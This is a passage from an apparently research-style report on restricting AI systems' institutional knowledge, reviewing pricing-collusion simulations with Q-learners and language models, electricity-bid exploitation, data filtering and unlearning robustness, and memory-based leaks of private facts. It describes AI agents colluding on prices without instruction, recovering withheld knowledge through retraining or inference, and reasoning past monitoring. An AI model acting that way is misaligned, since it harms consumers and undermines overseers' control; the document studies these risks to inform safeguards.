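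A price history seems more likely to reveal how an economy is arranged than to supply operational facts about it. It would not contain a customs officer's name, for example. Developers can reveal even less by supplying averages instead. Hayek complained that statistics lump together things that differ in location and quality, and averaging hides local facts for the same reason. It also makes the design worse wherever those differences matter.

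### Whether an optimizer could hold the knowledge instead

An optimizer that had all the facts behind prices could in principle do without the prices. Economists spent decades debating a similar question, whether a socialist government could plan production rationally without markets for machines and materials.

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Mises (1920) argued that a socialist economy could not calculate whether a project was worth the resources it used. His example was a proposed railway, which would make transporting some goods less expensive but use up labour, iron, coal and machines. Comparing the savings with the inputs requires a common unit. Money provides one, but in his view machines and materials have money prices only if private owners trade them.

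Lange (1936), in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism*, replied that a planning board could find the prices by trial and error. Under his scheme, which *Capitalism as socialism* outlines, consumer goods and labour have real markets. The board sets accounting prices for everything else, raising them when there is a shortage and lowering them when there is a surplus. By the 1960s, in *The Computer and the Market*, Lange thought a computer could solve the equations "in less than a second", though he accepted that some economic processes would be too complex for any computer.

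He also wanted long-term planners to calculate future shadow prices, because current prices reflect present conditions, which a large investment changes. A transit network lasts for decades, so its designers need some estimate of what power and labour will cost over that time. A restricted optimizer would have to get that estimate from somebody else.

Hayek's main objection was that the facts that go into the equations are never available to one mind, so solving the equations quickly doesn't help much. Shalizi argues that the computing is hard as well. The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. In 2012 a good commercial program could solve a linear programme with that many variables in minutes, and he generously assumes one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so planners have to treat each product in each place as a separate variable. The work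 grows roughly as n³·⁵, where n is the number of variables, so a thousand locations multiply the time by about 30 billion, and one plan takes a thousand years. A computer a million times faster would finish in about nine hours. With a million locations, though, the faster computer would need some 30 million years.

No known method makes it easier to calculate only the prices, and let firms do the rest, than to calculate the whole plan. Shalizi also knows of no good mathematical way to deal with people who lie to the planners about what they have. Even honest data can take a lot of work to clean, and *Optimizing things in the USSR* repeats one researcher's complaint that he spent 90% of his time doing so.

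Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, think that very capable AI weakens both objections. They model a company with a headquarters and local managers, such as a chain of cafés. If a manager's knowledge of her neighbourhood can't be transferred, the company does better when she owns the café, because she then has more reason to invest in learning about it. AI could turn such knowledge into data that headquarters can copy, and could also let headquarters process more of it. Once the knowledge is transferable, central ownership of N similar cafés is better whenever

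λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1) / (N − 1))

Here K is the number of cafés that headquarters can handle at once, λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and α is the fraction of the return she could get without headquarters. With ten cafés and α = 0.2, coordination has to multiply returns by about 2.5 if headquarters can handle five cafés at once, but by only about 1.24 if it can handle all ten.

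The model assumes that AI can absorb local knowledge and shows when central control would then be worthwhile. It doesn't measure how much AI can absorb. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that rare situations with little data may remain difficult. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that knowledge can also move from the centre to local decision-makers, since a café owner with good AI could do the forecasting that once required a head office. He also questions drawing large conclusions about Hayek and socialism from a model of a firm. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* argues that people who get tailored advice from AI agents may put less effort into learning for themselves, and that this effort also adds to what their community knows.

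Most of these obstacles concern planning for a whole economy. Shalizi himself thinks planning works within limited domains if the planners have good data. An AI system wouldn't need to know the value of winter coats in Smolensk to gain leverage over one steel supplier. The calculation debate is therefore a poor reason to expect that AI systems can't hold enough institutional knowledge to be dangerous. It better supports the view that a design optimizer can manage without most of that knowledge, because prices substitute for much of it. But if Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are right about the gains from coordination, companies will have a growing incentive to supply the knowledge anyway.

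### Designing in tonnes and gigajoules

A cautious developer could leave prices out and have the optimizer minimize a physical quantity. This works well when one quantity dominates. Shalizi recalls that his first linear programming problem was to find the diet that gives astronauts all their nutrients with the least mass of food. In a station roof, no single quantity dominates in this way. The figures below assume that concrete weighs 2.4 tonnes per cubic metre, and that it takes roughly 20 gigajoules to produce a tonne of steel and 1 gigajoule to produce a tonne of concrete.

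| What the optimizer minimizes | Steel roof | Concrete roof | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money, with steel at $1,600 | $110,000 | $125,200 | Steel |
| Money, with steel at $2,400 | $150,000 | $134,800 | Concrete |
| Mass | 50 tonnes | 492 tonnes | Steel |
| Energy | 1,000 GJ | 720 GJ | Concrete |
| Labour | 600 hours | 1,400 hours | Steel |

An optimizer that minimizes mass always picks steel, which wastes $15,200 when steel costs $2,400, and one that minimizes energy always picks concrete, which wastes the same amount when steel costs $1,600. Neither can respond to a tariff or a shortage. Mises made this point about labour hours. A planner who counts only hours will treat two articles that each take ten hours of work as equally costly, even if one uses twice as much of a scarce material.

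If the optimizer minimizes energy plus some multiple of mass, that multiple acts as a price. The optimizer switches from concrete to steel once the multiple exceeds about 0.63 gigajoules per tonne, and the right value can't be derived from physics. Developers could disguise the actual prices by expressing them in hours of labour, so that steel is listed at 32 or 48 hours a tonne. This hides the currency without changing the choice of roof, but a system that knew typical steel prices could still guess whether wages were high or low.

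Physical quantities are even less useful for deciding whether to build something at all. Mises argued in *Human Action* that before anyone designs a hydroelectric station, they need to know whether it is the most economical way to produce the energy. Monetary calculation also omits some things people value. Mises admitted that the accounts for a waterworks would leave out the beauty of the waterfall it spoiled, except perhaps for the loss of tourists. Someone has to add such things separately, whether the optimizer uses money or physical units.

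The best compromise is probably for the optimizer to return both roofs, with the tonnes, gigajoules and hours that each requires, and for engineers outside the system to apply the prices. The tariff can then influence the design without entering the system. This is easy with two roofs, but in a design with dozens of inputs, nearly every candidate will use less of something than the others do, and the engineers could have thousands to price.

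## Experiments with learning algorithms in simulated markets

Unlike a design optimizer, which takes prices as given, a program that sets a price, observes what it earns and tries again can learn things about a market that no price list contains. Economists have simulated such programs many times, mainly because they worry that pricing software could learn to keep prices high without anyone arranging it. The simulations are also an unusually clean test of the enabling claim, because the learner can start with no institutional knowledge and the experimenters control everything it receives.

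### Two sellers and fifteen prices

In the best-known experiment, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which two programs set prices for two competing sellers. If the prices are p₁ and p₂, the first seller's share of the potential customers is

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

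The 1 at the end represents customers who buy nothing. Each unit costs 1 to make, so with 100 potential customers the profits per period work out roughly as follows:

| Prices | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22 | 22 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 34 | 34 |
| The first charges 1.66, the second 1.92 | 41 | 20 |

When both sellers charge 1.47, neither can gain by changing its own price, so this is the competitive outcome. A monopolist who owned both products would charge 1.92. Two separate sellers could together earn as much by also charging 1.92, but each would be tempted to undercut the other for a one-time gain of about 7. If undercutting ended the high prices for good, the seller who did it would lose more than 11 in every later period.

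Each program used Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error. It could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices of the previous period. That makes 225 possible situations and a table of 3,375 cells, one for each price in each situation. A cell holds an estimate Q of the long-run profit from charging price a in situation s. After each period the program updates one cell:

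new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (π + δ × highest Q in the next situation)

Here π is the profit the program has just earned, δ is the weight it gives to the future, and α is the learning rate, which was 0.15 in the main case. In period t, the program charges a random price with probability e^(−βt), and otherwise the price with the highest Q. With β at 0.000004, about two-thirds of its choices are still random after 100,000 periods, and about 2% after a million.

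Calvano and colleagues measured the result with a profit gain index:

Δ = (π − πN) / (πM − πN)

In this formula, π is the average profit per seller once behaviour has settled, πN is the competitive profit and πM is the monopoly profit. The profit gain is therefore 0% under competition and 100% under monopoly. The experiments covered 10,000 combinations of α and β, and the average gain was between 70% and 90%. It was 85% in the main case, 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. When the programs gave little weight to future profits (δ = 0.35), it fell to 16%, much of which could come from the coarse spacing of the prices.

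To check whether the high prices simply meant that the programs had learned badly, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program responded by cutting its own price, and both then climbed back to their old prices, mostly within five to seven periods. For example, from a starting price of 1.78, the other program dropped to about 1.54 whether the original cut was large or small. This punishment made the original cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Nobody had told the programs to punish price cuts, and they could communicate only through prices.

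The programs started with no institutional knowledge and ended up earning most of the extra profit a monopolist would make. But they gained some of that knowledge while setting prices, because they learned from prices and profits alone how a competitor responds to a price cut. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a system can do without institutional knowledge, and much stronger evidence that developers can't keep such knowledge out of a system just by choosing the training data.

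Much of what the programs learned was specific to the rival they had trained with. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners and turned off the random choices, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

### Slow learning and simple markets

One objection is that the programs learned too slowly to matter. At the midpoint of the range of settings, they needed 850,000 periods on average to settle down, which is 97 years if prices change every hour.

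Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise well before then, and that firms could train their programs in simulations first. The test with new partners gives the second point some support, although a simulated rival may be a poor guide to a real one. Calvano and colleagues also expected more advanced algorithms to learn faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested this with a method that updates its estimates for similar prices together instead of one at a time. His programs could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, or about six years of hourly prices. However, the programs' punishments made a one-period price cut unprofitable in only 36% of cases.

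Frick also cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. Margins rose by almost a third where nearby competitors adopted pricing software, and hardly changed where only one station did. The rise took a couple of years, much less time than in the simulations, which suggests that the stations used better software or that something else was involved.

The market is also very simple. Calvano and colleagues varied costs, demand and the number of sellers, but mostly one at a time. Random entry and exit by a competitor reduced the gain the most, to under 60%. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that there is no evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices, and that the collusion disappears if the programs explore enough. But simpler methods can have a similar effect. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive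 Prices* (2026), programs that fit an incorrect model of demand and then choose the price that looks best also end up charging more than the competitive price, without any threats.

Economists disagree about whether the Q-learners really collude. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports that Abada and Lambin attribute the high prices to imperfect exploration, meaning that the programs never discover that undercutting would be profitable. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes studied programs that also work out what they would have earned at other prices, which requires some economic theory. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) reports a proof that updating all the estimates together in this way prevents collusion between simple Q-learners. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues answer in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the dispute depends on how programs explore, and that programs which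 explore at random do learn genuine collusion.

The distinction matters a great deal to a competition authority, but less to the claim that knowledge enables action, because the sellers get the extra profit either way. It matters more to that claim that a little economic theory can lower a learner's profits when its competitors know it too. If each seller understands that undercutting the other is profitable, both may end up at the competitive price, so more knowledge doesn't always bring more resources.

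### Language models as price setters

A language model has already learned a good deal of economics before it enters a simulated market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 run each seller in a market for 300 periods. In every period the model received its production cost, a price above which no customer would buy, the results of the last 100 periods, and notes it had written for itself. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

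Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions, and prices settled above the competitive level under both. Profits came close to those of a monopolist when the instructions repeated that profit was the priority. Prices were lower under the other set, which mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the first set. Average profit per seller was 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly, or about 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

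They also tested whether the model's written reasoning affected its prices. They reran an early period after replacing the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount.

Some of this knowledge came from training. Before showing the model any market data, Fish and colleagues asked whether pricing below a competitor would usually sell more, and it answered yes all 20 times. It also wrote about price wars unprompted. But it can't have remembered the right price, because the market was invented and the researchers multiplied all the money amounts by 1, 3.2 or 10 in different runs. It had to find the price from feedback, and it needed its notes to do so reliably. In a simpler test with one seller, GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all 12 runs with its notes and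 in 6 of 12 without them.

Better learning methods explain part of the fall from 850,000 periods to 300, because Frick's programs needed only 50,000 and knew no more economics than the Q-learners. The remaining gap is large, but the systems differ in too many ways for it to measure the value of prior knowledge. The gap does fit the graded reading of the enabling claim, in which knowledge helps by degrees.

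Collusion between language models is also easy to disrupt. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar market with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open-source reasoning model. They instructed "patient" agents to maximize profit over a long period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
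| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learner | 2–8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |

Keppo and colleagues suggest that a Q-learner can't interpret the pricing patterns that a language model uses to signal cooperation. The result for unequal data is more relevant to restricting knowledge. An agent that sees less of its competitor's past prices has trouble detecting a price cut, so it can't credibly threaten to punish one. Withholding this live operational data removed most of the price increase, even though both agents had presumably learned the same economics in training.

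Such systems can coordinate production as well as prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which language models chose how much of several products to make and divided the market among themselves by specializing, again without communicating directly.

### Bidders in auctions and electricity markets

Fish and colleagues also had pairs of language models bid repeatedly for an item worth v to each of them. The higher bidder won and paid its own bid, so competition should have pushed both bids up to v and left no profit. After each round, each bidder was told whether it had won and what bid would have been enough to win. Average profit was 0.115v when the instructions mentioned that lower bids mean lower payments, but 0.006v when they mentioned instead that higher bids win more often. Both facts were surely already available to GPT-4, so the difference must come from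 which one the instructions mentioned.

Wholesale electricity markets also use repeated bidding, and researchers have built many bidding agents that learn in simulated versions of these markets. *Machine learning applications for electricity market agent-based models* (2022) systematically reviews this research, and *Exploring market power using deep reinforcement learning for intelligent bidding strategies* (2020) uses such agents to study market power, a seller's ability to raise the price.

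An invented example shows what a learning algorithm could discover. Suppose that every generator is paid the highest accepted bid, and the rules cap bids at $200 per megawatt-hour. One company can supply 40 megawatts at a cost of $20 per megawatt-hour. Its rivals can supply 70 megawatts in total and always bid $30.

| Demand | Hourly profit from bidding $20 | Hourly profit from bidding $200 |
|---|---|---|
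| 60 megawatts | $400 | $0 |
| 100 megawatts | $400 | $5,400 |

When demand is 100 megawatts, the rivals can't meet it alone, so the market has to buy 30 megawatts from the company at whatever price it asks. A program that tried both bids at different levels of demand and recorded its profits would soon learn to bid $200 whenever demand exceeded about 72 megawatts. It would have found a chokepoint and a valuable feature of the market's rules without reading them, and the people who run the market would have learned about it from the higher cost of power.

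A real market might have unnoticed patterns like this, but a simulation can contain patterns that the real market lacks, so a bidder that does well in a simulation may have learned only about the simulation. *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework* (2026) proposes a way to assess the validity of simulated electricity markets with learning bidders.

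### Simulated businesses

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) has a language model run a simulated vending machine business over a long period. The model can read and write emails, research products with a search engine, and check its stock and money. A second AI agent stands in for the people who would physically stock the machine, collect the cash and set the prices. The model starts with a machine and an account, so it does not have to establish itself as a business first.

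The model already knows what a soft drink is and how to write to a wholesaler. It can find suppliers by searching, but it has to learn from feedback what sells at this vending machine and at what price. Newer benchmarks make the feedback harder to use. In MerchantBench, sellers get results after different delays, and E-Commerce Bench adds several online stores that share stock and receive payments after a delay.

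Current agents are still rather poor at some business tasks. In *AutoVend* (2026), an agent manages a network of vending machines from a shared warehouse and pays for every restocking visit. Four of the five language-model agents did worse than a rule-based stock-control program. The models contain far more information about retail than the program does, so general knowledge of business was clearly not enough. They seem to be poor at coordinating deliveries and stock over many steps. AI agents running real shops have had to do the same kind of work.

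### What a fixed set of actions prevents

The programs in the experiment by Calvano and colleagues can only choose among 15 prices. They can't message each other, buy out a competitor or lobby for a tariff, and learning can't change that. A fixed set of permitted actions is in this respect a stronger safeguard than withheld knowledge, because a system can't get around it by inference.

However, the set restricts single actions much more than plans. Choosing one of fifteen prices in each of 225 situations allows about 10²⁶⁴ different strategies. A reviewer could approve every price on the list as ordinary and still get collusion, because collusion is a pattern in how the prices follow one another. Limits on the range of actions are more useful. In the electricity example, a cap of $33 would make the high bid less profitable than the low one, even for a bidder that understood the market completely.

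The protection also depends on the actions being narrow. Sending an email counts as one action, but an email can contain an order, a bribe or a proposal to fix prices. Fish and colleagues note that in a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs, an AI company, language models that could communicate by means other than prices used those means to collude.

An AI transit designer that can only submit drawings could not fix prices, but if it learned each time whether the city had approved its drawing, it could gradually work out what the council likes, much as the pricing programs learned how their rivals behaved. Drexler's proposal to return a system to a saved state after each job would prevent this in a system that needs thousands of attempts to learn. It would be less effective against a language model, which can learn from the record of earlier attempts within a single job, so developers would also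 have to limit the number of attempts per job.

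## Experiments that withhold knowledge from language models

A language model picks up most of its knowledge of institutions during pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. To keep a subject out of the model, developers can filter the text beforehand, which is the nearest practical equivalent of Drexler's knowledge metering. They can also try to remove the subject from the finished model, a method called unlearning. Most of the experiments have withheld medicine or biology, but they give a fair idea of whether missing knowledge stays missing when a model is in use.

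### What filtering removes

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) withheld dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful applications) from language models. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text. The stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main part of pretraining. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the last part of pretraining and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

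The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the missing subject when they had to judge each possible answer separately. Their scores on general knowledge, reading and common sense didn't noticeably fall. Multiple-choice tests can mislead, though. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-option questions, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

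Removing a whole document discards useful text if only one sentence in it concerns the unwanted subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They withheld medical knowledge while trying to keep biology, in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams, and one of the filtered models wrote in a free-form answer that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Compared with an unfiltered model, the token-filtered model did slightly worse in biology and about as well in other subjects.

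Both kinds of filtering worked better in larger models, but these models are all small by current standards. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from a few examples that slip through the filter or that it finds with a search tool.

### How firmly the knowledge stays out

A model may fail a test because it lacks the knowledge, or because training has taught it not to use knowledge it still has. Researchers can roughly distinguish the two cases by retraining the model on the missing subject. Quick recovery suggests that the model still had the knowledge before retraining.

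Further training undoes unlearning more easily than it undoes filtering. Rathi and Radford compared filtering with a well-known unlearning method called RMU, which scrambles a model's internal representation of the unwanted subject and is meant to leave everything else unchanged. Among their largest models, the one treated with RMU caught up with an ordinary model after training on a thirteenth as much medical text as the token-filtered model needed. Unlearning can also damage harmless knowledge, and *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) describes a method for finding such gaps.

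The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted 10,000 steps of retraining meant to restore the withheld knowledge. This retraining used about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, another safeguard, which disrupts a finished model's processing of the unwanted subject. Companies often adapt models to their own documents, so a restriction has to survive harmless retraining as well as attacks.

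O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps isn't many. They think the bigger obstacle for an attacker may be getting good text on the missing subject, since a research dataset and test of this kind cost more than $200,000 to make. That obstacle hardly exists for institutional knowledge, because anyone can download statutes, annual reports and newspapers.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make the ignorance more durable. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed text, so that the model got worse at predicting it. The results for their largest model, with about a billion parameters, were as follows:

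| Method | Medical text needed to catch up | Increase in loss on biology questions |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million tokens | 0.44 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million tokens | 1.13 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million tokens | 1.01 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million tokens | 0.59 |

A model has caught up when its loss on medical articles, a measure of how poorly it predicts the right answer, is as low as that of a model trained on all the data. Suppression multiplied the text needed to catch up by about 20, and it harmed performance on biology less than token filtering or RMU did. Still, two million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining text.

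The figure for document filtering, 100,000 tokens, is about the length of a novel and is hard to reconcile with the 300 million tokens that the models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood. Different measures probably explain much of the gap. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by learning only their style and vocabulary, whereas *Deep Ignorance* tested models on facts. For a plan that depends on particular facts, the factual test seems more relevant.

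Some developers already rely on filtering training data other than ordinary text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the developers of the biological models Evo 2 and ESM3-open left certain data out of training, and that it was still unknown how well this withstands retraining.

### Supplying the missing text

A model that resists retraining may still use the missing knowledge if the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert would find hard alone but trivial with a particular scientific abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, so it complements filtering, but no combination of safeguards withstood retraining and supplied passages together.

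O'Brien and colleagues find this less worrying where the information is easy to search for, because a person who wanted to misuse it could search for it directly. That is a fair point about misuse, but it doesn't reassure developers who fear the system's own plans, because a search tool would give the system the information they tried to withhold.

Language models recover withheld skills less easily than withheld facts. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. The researchers gave models of this kind a few sample programs in Python, which dates from the 1990s, and 100 attempts at each of a set of programming problems. The models solved some, but every correct answer was a single simple line or a small change to one of the samples. In the best example, talkie turned a function that encodes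 a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus.

Much institutional knowledge is on the easy side of this divide. One sentence can fully convey an operational fact such as who signs a supplier's contracts. Knowing how a city council tends to react to a proposal is closer to a skill, although many documents describe that too.

Withholding knowledge forces a system to acquire it where its overseers can see. Rathi and Radford expect that an advanced model that lacks knowledge of a subject would have to reason about it at length in writing, which gives monitoring software more to detect. Similarly, an AI transit designer that has to look up who owns the steelworks would leave a search query. This helps only if someone checks the queries and can tell a suspicious one from an engineer's ordinary question about delivery times.

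Developers could also keep nearly all facts outside the model and control access to them. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) introduced models that learn during pretraining to look up facts in a database instead of storing them. A developer can make such a model forget a fact by deleting its entry. *Co-LMLM* (2026) tested a later version and found that deleting entries left the model's other abilities intact, whereas unlearning by retraining harmed them.

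In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) tested whether a model could still produce facts that had been deleted from its database. Two of their three subjects were countries and politicians, so this is one of the few experiments on anything like institutional facts. Across 12,228 deletions, the model returned the deleted answer in only 0.11% of cases when it couldn't consult the database. When it could, the rate was 0.7% with the original database and 13.6% with databases that contained near-copies of the deleted facts. For example, if the entry for the capital of the United States was deleted, the model could still answer from an entry giving Washington as the seat of the country's government. With the databases that contained near-copies, the model answered only about a third of the questions correctly before any deletion, so the near-copies preserved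 roughly two-fifths of its accuracy.

It therefore seems possible to keep the model itself from knowing simple facts of this kind, but the developer then has to find every other entry that reveals them.

### Inferring what nobody supplied

A model can also recover a withheld fact that no document states. Treutlein and colleagues tested this in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), which followed up 2023 work by Berglund and colleagues. In the earlier study, a model trained on descriptions of a fictional German-speaking chatbot answered in German when prompted as that chatbot. In the 2024 study, as summarized in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), language models received further training on examples that each gave partial information about a concept. The models could work out the concept and use it in quite different tasks, even when no single example was enough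 to identify it. A person could identify an unnamed city in the same way from its distances to several named ones.

Later work reports similar findings. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models use facts from earlier training to interpret examples they see later. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model trained to give 19th-century names for birds began to behave in general as if it came from the 19th century.

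However, these models had already been trained on a great deal of text. Old bird names can point a model to a particular century only if its training data included something about that century. The results show how hard it is to hide one fact from a broadly trained model, but they are much weaker evidence about a system that starts with almost no knowledge, like the compressed learner Drexler proposed. Removing a few sensitive facts from a general-purpose model may well be the least secure way to withhold knowledge.

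### Text about institutions is everywhere

O'Brien and colleagues point out that models can still produce toxic text after it is filtered from their training data, and are sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on it. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but fails for general tendencies, which a model can show without precise knowledge.

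Some institutional knowledge is easier to filter out of training data than the rest. A firm's signing rules are precise and appear in very few documents, so a filter could probably remove them. But a reader can learn from novels, news stories, court reports and arithmetic problems about interest that banks lend money, contracts bind people and officials can refuse permits. A filter that looked for "company", "council", "permit" and "bank" would flag a large part of any general collection of text.

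A model can also learn a surprising amount from small leaks of the withheld material. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from scraps of it quoted in English documents. Levine and colleagues had the same problem with talkie. They tried to remove every document written after 1930, but some had the wrong date, and some old books had modern introductions or footnotes. An earlier version of talkie learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws, and the later one learned a little about the United Nations and the division of Germany. When asked about 1936, talkie named Roosevelt and three of his laws, but misdated two of them.

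A classifier for institutional text would probably make more mistakes than one for medicine, because the subject's boundaries are less clear. When Rathi and Radford added random errors to their labels, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering considerably less effective. Removing more text compensated for a poor classifier in large enough models, but it also made the models worse at everything.

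Withholding institutional knowledge would also harm subjects that developers of a restricted system want to keep. Withholding medicine did the most harm to biology, the subject closest to it. The subjects closest to institutional knowledge are engineering and logistics, whose texts are full of budgets, safety codes and delivery dates.

Historical models are perhaps the closest thing to a large-scale test. They include talkie and the model described in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026). Levine and colleagues compared talkie with a model of the same design, trained with the same amount of computing but on web text. Talkie did about as well at basic language understanding and arithmetic but worse on tests of knowledge. Leaving out questions that no one could have answered in 1930 closed about half of the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that scanning errors in old documents and a different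 mix of subjects account for the rest.

A model can lack almost a century of facts about governments and firms and still read and count. But talkie learned from newspapers, patents and court cases, so it presumably understands companies, creditors and bribes fairly well. It lacks particular facts and later laws, but much of its general understanding of institutions would still apply today.

No published experiment appears to have withheld institutional knowledge as a whole and then tested whether the model could still do engineering work or plan to gain influence. Researchers could use the twin design to do this. They could train two models on data that differed only in its institutional text, then give both the same tasks, first without reference documents and then with them. Commercial filtering doesn't provide this test because it has other aims. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026),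 for example, describes filtering out harmful content, duplicates and unnecessary personal data. That might remove an official's private telephone number, but not an account of what the official's department does.

### Resetting between tasks

Drexler proposed stopping a system from accumulating knowledge by returning it to a saved state after each job. A plain language model comes close to this by default, because using it doesn't change its parameters and each new conversation starts with no record of earlier ones. Developers of AI agents now deliberately undo this by adding a memory that stores notes from each session and retrieves them later, so that users don't have to repeat themselves.

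*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested what such notes reveal together. For example, a user might mention the date of an appointment in one session and a booking code in another, while a directory entry in a third lists the code as a counselling programme at a particular clinic. Together, the three sessions show that the user is going to counselling there on that date, though no single session does.

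Yang and colleagues invented 288 cases of this kind. In each, they gave an agent an ordinary later task that didn't require the hidden fact, and told the agent not to volunteer private details. They counted a case as a disclosure if the agent stated the whole fact in at least two of three attempts.

| What the agent could see | Cases with a disclosure | Helpfulness (0 to 3) | Answers that refused all or part of the task |
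|---|---|---|---|
| The task alone | 0% | 0.94 | 53% |
| Notes from one of six memory systems | 5.9–13.9% | 1.68–1.82 | 6–10% |
| All earlier sessions in full | 22.9% | 1.83 | 4% |

These figures probably understate how often the agent could have worked out the fact, because it was told not to reveal such facts. They also come from a fairly small model. On the other hand, the clues in these cases were designed to fit together, and clues in real records may fit less neatly.

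An agent that helped to build the transit network for a year would collect clues of the same kind. One job might reveal who approves the diversion of water mains, another that a single firm makes the signalling, and a third that this firm is short of cash. The agent would have a good engineering reason to know each fact. Resetting it after every job would prevent it from combining them, but the first row of the table suggests that this would also make it less helpful. Without its history, the agent in that experiment refused more than half the time and was about half as helpful.

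A reset also has to cover every place where the agent can leave notes, including shared files and its old emails. If "build the signalling system" counts as one job, the agent may have years to combine the facts before any reset.

Removing the links between details, but not the details themselves, may be a middle course. In a separate test on some of the cases, Yang and colleagues removed the shared names and codes that connected one session to another, and this could stop the agent from stating the hidden fact. The developers of a transit agent could similarly give each supplier a new code name in every job. This would make it harder for the agent to piece together information about any one firm, but the agent would also fail to recognize the firm that delivered late last time.

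Drexler allowed for a more relaxed policy, in which a system keeps compact technical results such as theorems, circuits and mechanical designs, but forgets the circumstances that produced them. The transit agent could keep its tunnel linings and station roofs and lose the correspondence with suppliers. Some information would still get through, since a set of designs in which every roof is concrete would suggest that steel was expensive.

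## Supply-chain and logistics systems in use

Delivery companies and online retailers started with optimizers that had little institutional knowledge and added knowledge until the plans were good enough to use. This is roughly the opposite of filtering, and their experience gives some idea of which facts a narrow task needs.

A program needs only the travel time between every pair of stops to calculate the quickest delivery route. This is the travelling salesman problem, which programs can solve exactly for the 100 to 200 stops of a typical van. But drivers don't follow the quickest route. *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (Cook, Held and Helsgaun, 2021) compares the quickest routes for 1,107 Amazon delivery rounds with the drivers' own routes, which took 12.9% longer, adding about 23 minutes to three hours' driving. The paper quotes Amazon's explanation that drivers know which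 roads are hard to navigate, when traffic is bad, where they can park and which stops go well together.

### Learning from Amazon's drivers

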